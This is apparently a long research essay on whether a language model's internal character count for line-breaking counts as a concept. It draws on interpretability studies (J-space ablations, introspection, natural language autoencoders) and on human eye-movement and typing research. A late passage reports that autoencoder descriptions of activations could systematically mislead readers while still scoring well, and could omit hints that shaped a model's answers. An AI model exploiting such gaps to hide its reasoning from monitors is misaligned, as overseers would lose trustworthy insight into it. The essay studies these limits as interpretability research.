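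While the model is predicting words, the grammatical states in this experiment behave like Stich's subdoxastic states, but the model can also produce a name for what they track. A person who has studied grammar can do the same, and we would say she has a concept of an adjective, but we wouldn't infer that this concept is what makes her put adjectives in the right place.

### Removing the J-space

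To test how far the distinction between routine and flexible use extends, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was likely to output next, to disrupt its silent reasoning but not its immediate output. They then compared how much the removal hurt performance on fourteen tasks.

Even the strongest version of this ablation hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment or grammar, and finding an answer in a given text. Accuracy on questions that need an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. Performance on summarising, translating and writing sonnets fell below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with its J-space intact. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate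 steps were then in the text.

The ablation usually didn't change the model's next-word predictions on ordinary text, but it did change predictions that depended on an unstated judgement about the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a plant's name.

These results make it plausible that a model would still wrap lines without its J-space, though line-wrapping was not among the fourteen tasks. The researchers admit that they can't predict which tasks will depend on the J-space. Translation is arguably as fluent and well practised as answering multiple-choice questions, yet the ablation damaged only one of them. The researchers suggest that one could define automatic processing as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. Under that definition, calling line-breaking automatic just means that it bypasses the J-space and doesn't explain why.

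### One variable or two

The answer "46" fits both interpretations raised earlier. Either a single representation of length becomes a concept when a question requires it, or the counter remains a bookkeeping variable that the model uses to form a separate thought that the length is 46.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the result as "the same information passing from an automatic to an accessible regime on demand". Their wording is compatible with both views, though it sounds like the single-representation view. Two different things can carry the same information, as a thermometer and a note of its reading do. The dispute depends on whether the model uses the same internal state in both tasks.

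The best argument for a single representation comes from ordinary concepts, which also lie mostly outside the J-space. The researchers asked the model to tell them about a concept, recorded the model's state, and subtracted the average state for a hundred other concepts. For a typical concept, only 6–7% of the resulting vector's variance lay in the J-space. When they repeated the swap from the soccer example using only this part, the new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector at equal strength achieved this in 5% of trials, and swapping pure J-lens vectors achieved it in 88%.

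So even a concept like rugby normally has a large silent part and a small reportable part. A defender of the single-representation view can say that the character count is the silent part of a concept of line length and the number word is the reportable part, which the model adds when needed.

The researchers took both parts of the rugby vector from the same state, in answer to the same request. Nobody has shown that the counter and the word "forty-six" are likewise parts of one representation, which weakens the comparison. The number 46 presumably has its own silent part, which the model would also use for a temperature or an age, and there is no reason to expect that part to resemble the coil on which Claude 3.5 Haiku represents its character count.

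Another experiment shows that an instruction can change what a model is ready to say about a property of a text while barely changing its underlying record of that property. The researchers showed the model a piece of JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" became much more active in the J-space. They also used a probe for whether code really was Python, after removing the probe's J-space component. The instruction barely changed the probe's reading, while real Python code changed it a great deal. They found the same pattern for tense, part of speech and capital letters.

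That is what one would expect if the J-space holds a separate description rather than the original record. The researchers suggest the same in their discussion, writing that the J-space "re-encodes that content in verbal format". They also cite Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that a model can hold the same fact about a character in two formats and use only one of them to answer explicit questions.

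Re-encoding would also be useful to the model. A line-breaking circuit can use any format that its own parts can read, but a number that might be needed to answer any question has to be in a format that many other circuits can use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, reports that many more of the network's components read from and write to J-space patterns than ordinary patterns, in some places about a hundred times as many.

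On balance, the evidence favours a counter and a separate number built from it. The test in the earlier discussion of reasoning was whether the model can use the number in ways that it can't use the counter. The swap suggests that it can, because the answer and its first letter follow the number word even when the counter should still hold a different value.

But the experiment doesn't trace where the number word comes from. The researchers say that all the tasks use the same underlying information, but they have no explanation for how anything enters the J-space. The model might convert its line-breaking count into a number, or it might count again from the lengths of the tokens when the question arrives. The "@@" illusion, in which a stray marker disturbed both line breaks and judgements of length, suggests a shared source. The test proposed earlier would show which the model does, by shifting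 the count itself and then asking about the line's length.

### Does the number amount to a thought about the line?

The number word passes part of the test of free combination. The model can state the word or give its first letter, and the same swap affects both answers. A representation of forty-six that works in both tasks is more flexible than the line-breaking circuit needs.

The generality constraint requires more, such as applying the same length to another line. Neither question in the experiment required the model to compare lines or to combine the length with another fact about the passage. The first-letter question is also about the number's name, and a model could find the first letter of "forty-six" the same way if the number were somebody's age.

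The lens can't fill this gap, because it lists words without showing how they fit together. The researchers' example is "spider", "legs" and "eight", which may all be active without the list showing which belongs to which. Similarly, when "length" and "forty" appear together, the lens doesn't show that the length is forty. The swaps help, since the model gives the number as its answer to a question about length. But they don't show whether the model has bound the number to a particular line or is just keeping the most relevant number available.

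McCoy and colleagues' technique of separating a filler from its role could test for that binding. It might show whether the model attaches the same representation of forty-six to this line, to the previous line and to a person's age. Repeating the swap with two lines of different lengths could also show whether changing one number reverses the model's judgement of which is longer.

### What the lens can miss

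The lens can find only things with single-token names. It registers "prompt injection" as two separate words that a reader has to put together. "Characters since the last line break" has no single-token name, so the lens can at best show a value such as "forty" or a related word such as "length". Bookkeeping features outside the J-space also lack single-token names. The researchers say these features encode "no nameable concept", but they name some of them in longer phrases, including the loop variable in a countdown and the first digit of a page range.

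In an invited commentary published by Anthropic, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, points out that many models split numbers into separate digits (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*; Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Such a model may well have a single direction for twenty-two, but the lens couldn't find it because no single token stands for that number. Anyone who repeated the line-length test on one of these models might see no number in the J-space and wrongly conclude that the model wasn't holding one.

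Swapping number words failed even in Claude. To test whether one J-space word can serve many purposes, the researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in prompts such as "The capital of France is". The swaps produced the right new answer in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with numbers. The number vectors were also only weakly active before any intervention. The researchers suggest that the model may work with small numbers outside the J-space, or that its working representation of a number doesn't line up with the vector for the number's token.

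This result is hard to reconcile with the line-length experiment, where swapping numbers worked reliably. The discrepancy might arise because the prompt stated the numbers in the failed test, while the model had to work out the line length itself, but this is a guess. Numbers that the model works out also appear in the lens during arithmetic. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers.

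The failure with number words limits what one can conclude when the lens shows no number, since the empty J-space during line-wrapping could mean that the lens missed something. But the same lens found numbers at many tokens in the same passages when the question required them, which makes the empty result more convincing. Something in the model changes with the task, even if the lens detects only part of it.

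The layer where counting happens is another problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku computes most of its character count in the first two layers, and the lens shows almost nothing in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers don't know whether those early layers contain nothing the model could report, or whether the lens fails there because it has to relate them to a distant final layer. If Sonnet 4.5 counts as early as Haiku does, its counter would lie outside the J-space partly because the lens shows so little in those layers. This is a reason not to define machinery as whatever lies outside the J-space.

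### The commentaries and a partial replication

Dehaene and Naccache helped develop global workspace theory, which inspired the research. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel without awareness, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that they can all draw on. They call the discovery of the J-space a landmark, and they count the line length among its closest parallels to human conscious access. They had corresponded with the Anthropic team while the paper was taking shape, and the team ran some of the experiments in response to their questions.

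They also list differences from the brain. In people, a stimulus tends to enter awareness all at once or not at all, and in their first draft they objected that the researchers hadn't shown this for the J-space. The team then fed the model blends of two country names and found that the model's activity settled sharply on one country or the other from about the layer where the J-space begins. A similar test for line length might be instructive, because a count is a matter of degree. If the model held a smooth count in its early layers but committed to one number in the J-space, that would be further evidence for two representations.

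The team also ran its proposed test of whether a model can deliberately avoid an idea. The model read about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name a country that the text was not describing. When the researchers removed "France" from the early part of the J-space, the model wrongly said "France" about five times as often, though it could still name France when that was the right answer. Avoiding an answer can therefore also be a sign that a model is using a concept. A similar test could ask the model for a number that is *not* the line's length.

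The third commentary is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious. They distinguish three claims of increasing strength. The first is that a model has some representations that it can report and reason with. The second is that those representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The third is that the stream has the full structure of a global workspace. They accept that the paper establishes the first claim, but they aren't yet convinced of the other two.

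Their distinction affects whether line length could count as a concept in the strict sense. If reportable representations form a unified stream, a length that enters it should be able to combine with the other contents, much as that sense requires. If they are only a collection, the length might reach the model's answers through a separate route that handles little besides questions about length. We can't tell from the eleven passages which is the case. Butlin and colleagues also warn that the J-space may only approximate the model's true workspace, whose units could be concepts instead of tokens.

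Nanda is less interested in the comparison with consciousness, but he is persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate results. He argues that such a memory should use the same direction for a concept when many circuits produce it and many others use it. If only one circuit reads what another writes, the two may use a format of their own. He was writing about concepts like basketball, but the argument also applies to the character count. It would explain why the count has one form inside the line-breaking circuit and another in the J-space, without assuming that lengths are less suited to thought than concepts like basketball.

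Nanda and two colleagues also tried to replicate the research using Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with mixed results. Swapping words weakly shifted the model's reports in the expected direction, and instructing the model to hold something in mind worked moderately well. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked. For questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked at least as well as swapping the step, so those results don't show that the model used the step. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, though Nanda thinks experimental error or the weaker model may explain the failures.

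He considers the core claims replicated, but his list of tests doesn't include the line-length swap. The failure with arithmetic also leaves some doubt about how well the method handles numbers in models other than Claude. An open model would also be good for testing what happens when the count is shifted and the model is then asked for the length, because Todd and colleagues have already located the count in Llama-3.1-8B.

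## Whether models and translation tools can describe these variables

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features approximates the sum, another computes its last digit from 6 plus 9, and together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

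Claude 3.5 Haiku could report the result of an addition but not how it computed it. It probably learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, and separately learned to add because that helped it predict text. Its account of how it measures the length of a line might be just as unreliable. If someone asked how it knew that a line had 46 characters, it might well say it had counted them one by one, which isn't what its attention heads do.

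Such a mistake wouldn't show that the model lacks a concept of line length. People have a concept of seven without knowing how their brains add 3 and 4, and they don't need to report on the brain state that carries the concept. Similarly, a typesetter can say "This line is 46 characters long" without knowing anything about her own mind, because the statement is about the text. If reportability is a mark of concepts, the model should be able to report the line's length, and its report should depend on its internal count. Research on introspection in language models offers ways to check for this dependence.

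### Injected concepts

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for a model's description of its own state to count as introspective. The description must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. The state must influence the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written. The model must also register that it is in the state before describing it, instead of translating the state straight into words. A model would fail this last criterion if it began "I am thinking about" and then said "love" only because it was inclined to say that word.

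The line-length answers in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* do well on the first three criteria, since they were nearly always correct and changed when the researchers swapped the number inside the model. They don't have to meet the fourth, which tests self-knowledge, because the question was about the line and not about the model. Having a concept doesn't require self-knowledge.

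In the main experiment, Lindsey recorded a model's activity on text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a control text. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's state while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it did, before it had written anything that could have revealed the injection, and linked the thought to loudness or shouting. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 detected and named injected concepts about 20% of the time.

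Capital letters are formatting, so this example is close to bookkeeping. But the model named what capitals usually convey, not the capitals themselves. Formatting may be easier for a model to report when it carries such a meaning, which a line length of 42 characters doesn't. One example can't establish that, and Lindsey didn't inject a character count.

Another experiment tested whether models use their earlier internal states. Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, and the model described it as an accident. When Lindsey also added a "bread" vector to the model's activity before that point, the model described the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on a record of its earlier representations as well as on the transcript.

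### Correct reports from the input alone

A model's correct report may not come from its internal state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines an experiment in which models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did at least as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues chose labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. They point out that even a superficial property such as sentence length could have made the original labels predictable.

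This objection is especially strong for line length, because the text completely determines the answer. The test proposed earlier, in which the count inside the model is changed but the text is not, would show whether a correct answer comes from the line-breaking counter.

Singh and colleagues also doubt that detecting an injection shows self-monitoring. They added a condition that used only the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without altering its activations. Four open models often reported an injection anyway, so they may have been detecting that something was unusual rather than that someone had altered their state.

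Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found even less evidence that models can report changes to their internal states. He altered the internal states of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 paired trials, their answers separated real changes from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A linear probe detected the changes with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, so the information was available in those models' internal states. A model that Ferrara fine-tuned for the task correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones.

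Open models do better when asked where a change happened. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) listed ten labelled tokens in a prompt, injected a concept at one of them, and asked for that token's label. Three models averaged between 44% and 66% correct, compared with 10% by chance. Selection may explain part of the difference from Ferrara's result, because Zou and colleagues kept only the concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials.

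Zou and colleagues traced these answers to two small groups of attention heads. Heads in the middle layers affect whether the model reports a change at all, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position. When they redirected those later heads to a different token, that token's label became the most frequent answer. A few attention heads can therefore be enough to carry a position inside the model to its output. However, each token had a label in the prompt, so the models didn't need to count, and their answers aren't reports of a position counter.

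### Training a model to report its own machinery

Ferrara's fine-tuned model raises the question of how many internal variables a model could learn to report. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) tested mixture-of-experts models on twelve kinds of question about their internals. Layers in these models contain many alternative subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A typical question was which expert the router in layer 17 had ranked highest for the token "cat".

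Ordinary training gives a model no feedback on how well it describes these variables. Geiping had a model hold a short conversation and answer a question about one of the conversation's tokens, then read the correct answer off the model's own activity and trained the model on it. He took each answer from the current version of the model because training changes how tokens are routed to experts. With outdated answers, the model could only have learned which expert usually goes with which word. To keep it from relying on such associations, he also gave less weight to questions that a lookup table of the most common answers would get right.

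The table shows results for his main model, which has 32 experts in each such layer. The model in the first row trained only on that question, and those in the other rows trained on groups of four related questions.

| Question about a token | Chance | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which expert ranked highest? | 3.1% | 19.0% | 70.5% |
| Which expert came second, third and so on? | 3.1% | 8.6% | 26.5% |
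| What share of the routing weight did the top expert get? | 1.0% | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| What was the likeliest next token, other than the one that followed? | under 0.01% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| How uncertain was the prediction, in bits? | 5.6% | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| From which layer on was the top prediction settled? | 4.2% | 40.2% | 42.1% |

When a lookup table of each word's usual expert gave the wrong answer, the model named the right expert 62.5% of the time, so it wasn't just repeating the usual expert. When two experts were almost tied and tiny rounding differences decided between them, the model named one of the two but did no better than chance at identifying which one was selected.

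These results are a problem for anyone who thinks being reportable makes a variable a concept. The number of the expert that handled "cat" is about as clear a case of bookkeeping as a language model contains. If being reportable made it a concept, fine-tuning could turn almost any internal variable into one.

The model failed to learn some variables, but these are no less like concepts than the ones it learned. It barely beat the lookup table when reporting the top expert's share of the weight and the layer at which the prediction settled. Yet it learned to report its uncertainty in bits and the number of an expert, which describes the same routing decision as the top expert's share. Some quantities are probably just harder to compute or to state exactly.

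A better reply is to count as concepts only the variables a model can report without special training. By that standard, line length in Claude Sonnet 4.5 qualifies and expert numbers don't. The standard makes concepts depend on a model's history, since of two models with identical counters, only the one that had learned to answer questions about length would have the concept. This is defensible because people also acquire concepts by learning. But the training adds something new, at least a path from the state to words, and may not make the original state any more of a concept. Geiping also found that routing shifted during training, so a trained model's reports are imperfect evidence about the original model.

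It seems better to treat reporting a variable as one way of using it among several. Geiping's models could answer in settings they hadn't trained on, including questions about tokens in their own earlier answers about routing. He did not test whether they could use the information in a new inference, such as whether expert 4 or expert 17 had handled more words in a sentence. A model that could do this would be using the expert's number much as the strict sense of "concept" requires. For line length, the question about the number's first letter was a small step toward testing this kind of inference.

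### Turning activations into text

Researchers can also translate a state into words without asking the model for a report. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two modified copies of a language model to work as a pair. The first, called the verbalizer, takes the list of numbers at one token in one layer and writes four or five short pieces of text about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to recover the original list. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and the researchers score the pair by the fraction of variance explained:

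score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean state)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the description helps no more than knowing the average. For three Claude models, the scores reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score does not require the verbalizer's text to be readable English, let alone true. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary texts, then penalised the verbalizer for moving far from that style.

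The descriptions capture some things that the model uses. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, the description of its state mentioned a rabbit, and the line ended with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions back into states, and added the difference between the two states to the model's activity. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

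Descriptions can also include numbers. In one test, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code-running tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491. The descriptions suggested that it was relying on an answer it had already worked out, and a separate circuit analysis supported this. As with 36 plus 59, the descriptions included the result but not the method of calculation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the tool that produces the descriptions can't currently reveal which algorithm a model uses.

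In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for methods in the descriptions by having a language model judge whether each one mentioned a technique that could plausibly have produced the answer. That test is too lenient to show whether a description is right, since Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of carrying the 1 would have passed it.

### Would the descriptions include a character count?

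The descriptions often cover formatting. Those for the couplet mention a line break after the last word and the line's place in a two-line joke. The instructions for the initial summaries also suggested details like an unclosed bracket or a list still missing its third item, so the method has no built-in bias against bookkeeping. But those instructions make a mention of an open bracket weaker evidence, because the verbalizer may have learned that such remarks belong in a description.

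No published study appears to have tested whether the descriptions recover a character count, a token's position or nesting depth. For several reasons, they would probably usually omit a character count.

The first is the layer the tool reads. The main autoencoders read one layer about two thirds of the way through the model, while Claude 3.5 Haiku builds its count in the first two layers. By that later layer, the count may be faint, or the model may have turned it into something else, such as the room left on the line. Depth affects what the descriptions contain. In Bazzani and Mossing's study of models with a secret word, the standard autoencoder revealed six of the words more reliably from an early layer than from the layer it was trained on.

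The count also lies mostly in six dimensions of a very large state, and a reconstruction score of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained. A verbalizer could therefore omit the count from every description with almost no loss in score. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that something similar happened in their tests, where descriptions became less informative about a book's historical period as training went on, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

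If a description did mention a count, the number might be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions are more accurate about themes than about details. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives the example of a description that quoted "Wearing my white jacket" when the text contained nothing like it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), an audit of a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, found that changing a specific claim usually made little difference to the reconstruction, and that only about 3% to 5% of such claims counted as grounded even with the most lenient threshold. "A line of about 42 characters" is the kind of detail that has little effect on the reconstruction score.

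Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can fully check whether the descriptions are accurate. If a verbalizer always wrote "60" for 42 and "42" for 60, and the reconstructor had learned to reverse the swap, the score would be the same but the descriptions would mislead readers. The proof doesn't show that this happens in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that the words mostly carry their ordinary meanings.

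Denamganaï's experiments show that descriptions can still leave out a lot. Readers could usually tell which conversation a state came from, but they did little better than chance at telling a true account of it from a false one that differed in a detail or two. He also gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint and tested whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Descriptions could likewise omit a character count that a probe can easily read.

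*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives a general reason for such gaps. A description only needs enough information for the reconstructor to pick out the state, so it can succeed without explaining what the state does. For example, "near the end of a line in a court ruling" might identify a state well without revealing that the model compares a count of 42 with a width of 50.

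The mouse experiment suggests a direct test. One could move the line breaks in a passage so that the same words end a line of 42 characters in one version and 22 in the other, and see whether the descriptions differ. If they did, one could change the number in a description, reconstruct the activity from the original and edited descriptions, add the difference to the model's activity, and check whether the model breaks the line in a different place. Claude 3.5 Haiku would suit this test because researchers have mapped its counter and trained an autoencoder on it. They might need a new autoencoder for an earlier layer, though.

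Another option is to ask an activation oracle about the count directly. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The benchmark in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) includes recovering the numbers in an equation from the activations, which is fairly close to recovering a count. However, an oracle asked for the length of a line might guess a typical length even if it found none in the activations. Oracles can also miss information that the activations contain. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes whether a state contains a piece of information from whether an oracle can put it into words.

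### Reporting, naming and describing

A model's ability to report a variable, a tool's ability to name it, and a person's ability to describe it can each occur without the others, though people often treat them as one ability.

Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. With almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from a tool's descriptions of the model's own activations than from the text itself. The activations evidently contained information that the model didn't use when it answered from the text. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone.

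This case also shows that a model's failure to report something is weak evidence that it lacks the concept. Qwen3-8B can presumably discuss the eighteenth century well, but it doesn't reliably apply that knowledge to the passage it is given, even though its activations contain the clues.

A person can sometimes describe these variables more fully than either the model or the translation tool can. Before Geiping's training, a researcher could state exactly which expert had handled a token, but the model could not. Researchers also described the method Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition, which the model itself described incorrectly. The concepts in such descriptions belong to the researchers, as they do in feature labels.

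The character count is unusual in that researchers can describe it in a short phrase and Claude Sonnet 4.5 can report its value when asked, but automatic labels for individual features in open models have tended to miss it. If a tool's description of a state leaves out the count, the model may still be able to report it.

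## Eye-movement control and other human bookkeeping

The view that a model's character count is machinery relies heavily on a comparison with people's eye movements during reading. Psychologists have measured these movements in detail and tested how much people know about them.

### Steering the eyes along a line

A reader's eyes rest on one spot for about a quarter of a second (a fixation) and then jump to another (a saccade). People see only a few letters sharply at a time, so the system that controls the eyes has to keep bringing new words into the centre of vision. To do this, it has to track where the eyes are pointing, how long the next word is and where the line ends. Readers can judge the length of the next word from the spaces around it, which they can see off to the side. The image on the retina isn't enough to work out where the eyes are pointing, so the brain also uses copies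 of the commands it sends to the eye muscles.

E-Z Reader, a computer model that Erik Reichle and colleagues introduced in 1998, describes how these quantities could guide the eyes within a line. The reader attends to one word at a time. When recognition reaches an early stage, the eye-movement system starts to prepare a saccade to the next word. When recognition is complete, attention moves on, usually before the eyes do. If the reader then recognises the next word quickly while still looking at the current one, the system can cancel the planned saccade and prepare one to the following word instead, which is how readers skip words. The system aims each saccade at the centre of a word but often misses, because long saccades tend to fall short and short ones tend to go too far.

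In E-Z Reader, a word's familiarity affects when the eyes move, but where they land depends mainly on the spacing of the text. Similarly, the line-breaking circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the length of the word "aluminum", not its meaning.

### The jump to the next line

The eye movement most like line-breaking is the return sweep, the long saccade from the end of one line to the start of the next. In *Return-sweep saccades in oral reading*, Adedeji, Vasilev and colleagues (2021) recorded the eye movements of 40 adults reading some passages silently and others aloud. The passages had about 11 lines, with an average of 64 characters per line. The table gives averages from 13,738 return sweeps.

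| Measure | Silent reading | Reading aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the return sweep | 55.1 characters | 57.7 characters |
| Launch point, from the end of the line | 5.2 characters | 3.7 characters |
| Landing point, from the start of the next line | 6.6 characters | 5.7 characters |
| Sweeps followed by a corrective jump to the left | 64% | 71% |
| Last fixation on a line | 204 ms | 237 ms |
| First fixation on a line, if no correction follows | 281 ms | 338 ms |
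| First fixation on a line, if a correction follows | 150 ms | 152 ms |
| All other fixations | 231 ms | 263 ms |

Readers stop about five characters before the end of a line, because they can make out the last few letters from there. When a silent reader's sweep to the next line needed no correction, it landed about four characters in. The eyes therefore moved forward about nine characters through the text, the same as in an ordinary saccade within a line. The first fixation on the new line is long, probably because the reader has had no chance to see those words in peripheral vision first.

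Readers aim return sweeps at a different kind of target from other reading saccades. *An eye-movement exploration into return-sweep targeting during reading* (2019) describes an experiment that varied the length of each line's first word and sometimes put it in bold. If readers aimed for the middle of the word, their eyes would have landed further right on longer words. Length made no difference, but bold type brought the landing point closer to the left margin. Readers therefore seem to aim for an area at a certain distance from the margin.

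*Return sweeps in reading* reports that return sweeps, the saccades from the end of one line to the start of the next, tend to fall short of their target by about 10%, so longer lines should produce larger errors. In the data from *Spelling ability influences early letter encoding during reading*, readers paused briefly before a correction after 63% of sweeps on short lines and 83% on long ones. The average landing point was also farther from the margin on long lines, at 8.0 characters compared with 5.4 on short ones, though the launch point hardly changed.

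The correction seems to depend almost entirely on the error. Reading aloud lengthened most fixations by at least 30 milliseconds, because the eyes have to wait for the voice, but it lengthened the brief fixations before a correction by only 2 milliseconds. This suggests that the eye-movement system responds to a signal that the eyes have landed in the wrong place, without waiting for speech or word recognition.

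The rest of the return sweep is less isolated. When people read aloud rather than silently, their eyes left each line about one and a half characters later and landed about one character closer to the margin of the next line. So an instruction about how to read can change eye control, much as a request for a ten-word sentence sets the countdown heads in Llama. If being affected by instructions meant that a system wasn't machinery, eye control wouldn't be machinery either.

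The two systems also measure different things, since a model counts characters while the eyes have to cover a distance in the visual field. Character count and distance are proportional in the fixed-width font that Adedeji and colleagues used, but larger type increases the distance without adding characters. They cite evidence that the eyes also land further from the margin in larger type, measured as a visual angle.

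### What people know about their own eye movements

In one of the three experiments in *People are unable to recognize or report on their own eye movements*, Clarke, Mahon and colleagues had people search crowded *Where's Wally?* pictures for a target described in a recording. Participants later saw each picture again with two eye-movement paths drawn over it, their own and another person's, and had to pick their own. They did no better than chance when the other person had looked for the same target, but were right 64% to 77% of the time when the other person had looked for something else. Clarke and colleagues conclude that people remembered what they had been looking for and inferred from this which path was theirs.

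In another experiment, people saw a photograph for three seconds, named about five objects in it, and then said whether they had looked directly at a particular object. Their answers mostly reflected which objects they remembered. The researchers estimated that people would say yes 63% of the time for an object they had named but not looked at, and only 33% for one they had looked at but not named.

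In the most direct test, participants moved their eyes to a cross, which on half of the trials jumped to a new place while their eyes were moving. Immediately afterward, they watched an animated replay of either their own eye movement or someone else's and judged whether it was theirs. They knew the question was coming and had almost no time to forget, but they were right only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Five of the 28 participants did better than chance, and the best scored 70%. People tended to claim accurate movements as their own and reject those that overshot and came back, regardless of how their own eyes had just moved. One weakness is that moving one's eyes feels nothing like watching a line move across a screen, so people might have some knowledge of the movement that the replay didn't test.

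Other studies found more awareness, especially of mistakes. Clarke and colleagues cite two of them. Mokler and Fischer told people to look away from a target, and the people noticed about half of the times they looked towards it by mistake. Belopolsky and colleagues' participants reported nearly two thirds of the times an irrelevant object drew their eyes. *The role of attention in eye-movement awareness* (Mahon, Clarke and Hunt, 2018) describes a similar experiment in which people reported only about a quarter of such errors. Clarke and colleagues suggest that errors were easier to notice in Belopolsky's study because the distracting objects were always far from the target. People may also need to look at the wrong object for a while to notice the error, since Mahon and colleagues found that people were more likely to notice longer errors.

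*Subjective report of eye fixations during serial search* (Marti, Bayet and Dehaene, 2015) provides the strongest evidence that people do know something about their eye movements. Eleven people looked for a red T among other red and green letters, and after each search clicked on every place they thought they had looked. About 55% of their fixations were close enough to a click to count as reported. Comparing the clicks with fixations from unrelated trials gave 22%.

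The researchers had also shown each display twice, without telling the participants. When they compared the clicks from one viewing with the fixations from the other, 53% still matched, so people might have got the places right by working out how they would normally search such a display. The order of the clicks had a correlation of 0.63 with the order of the fixations in the search people had just done, but only 0.11 with the order in the other viewing, so they evidently remembered something about that particular search.

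About 31% of the clicks marked places where the eyes had never stopped. Searches took longer when people made more of these false reports, and fixations just before or after them lasted 206 milliseconds instead of 182. Marti and colleagues suggest that people had shifted their attention to those places without moving their eyes.

If so, people may be reporting the course of their search, including shifts of attention, rather than the signals that steer their eyes. This would explain why they recalled an effortful search better than they recognised a single saccade. However, Mahon and colleagues found no link between noticing an error and their measure of attention to the wrong object, which doesn't fit this explanation.

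Training doesn't necessarily make people more aware of their eye movements. *In pursuit of saccade awareness* (Klanke, Ohl and colleagues, 2026) examines the small saccades that help the eyes keep up with a moving target. The researchers placed striped bands above and below the target's path. The bands were normally invisible but could flash into view when the eyes jumped. Even with this cue, people were almost completely unable to tell whether they had made a saccade, and they were no better after four sessions. When told to make one, they more often said that they had, whether or not it was true. Geiping's language model, by contrast, learned to report which of its experts had handled a word, though he trained it on the correct answers.

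None of these experiments tested return sweeps. A reader knows that she has moved to the next line, but she could know this from the words she is reading. She probably could not say that her eyes landed seven characters into the line and then jumped back.

### The two loops of skilled typing

Typing is a useful second case because people learn it deliberately. *Typing expertise in a large student population* (2022) summarises Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump's influential account, in which skilled typing involves two control loops. The outer loop retrieves the word to type, and the inner loop turns it into keystrokes automatically. Beginners have to use working memory for every step, including finding the keys.

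Logan and Crump tested this separation by asking skilled typists to type only the letters that belonged to one hand. The typists slowed down and made more mistakes. When the experimenters marked the same letters by colour, typing didn't suffer in this way. The difficulty therefore came from monitoring which hand would type each letter, not from choosing letters. Normally the inner loop handles the choice of hand without the outer loop monitoring it.

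In a 2010 experiment, researchers secretly altered what appeared on the screen, sometimes correcting a typist's mistake and sometimes adding one to a correctly typed word. In their reports, typists tended to take credit for the corrected words and blame for the added mistakes. But their typing slowed after their own mistakes, including the corrected ones, and didn't slow after the added ones.

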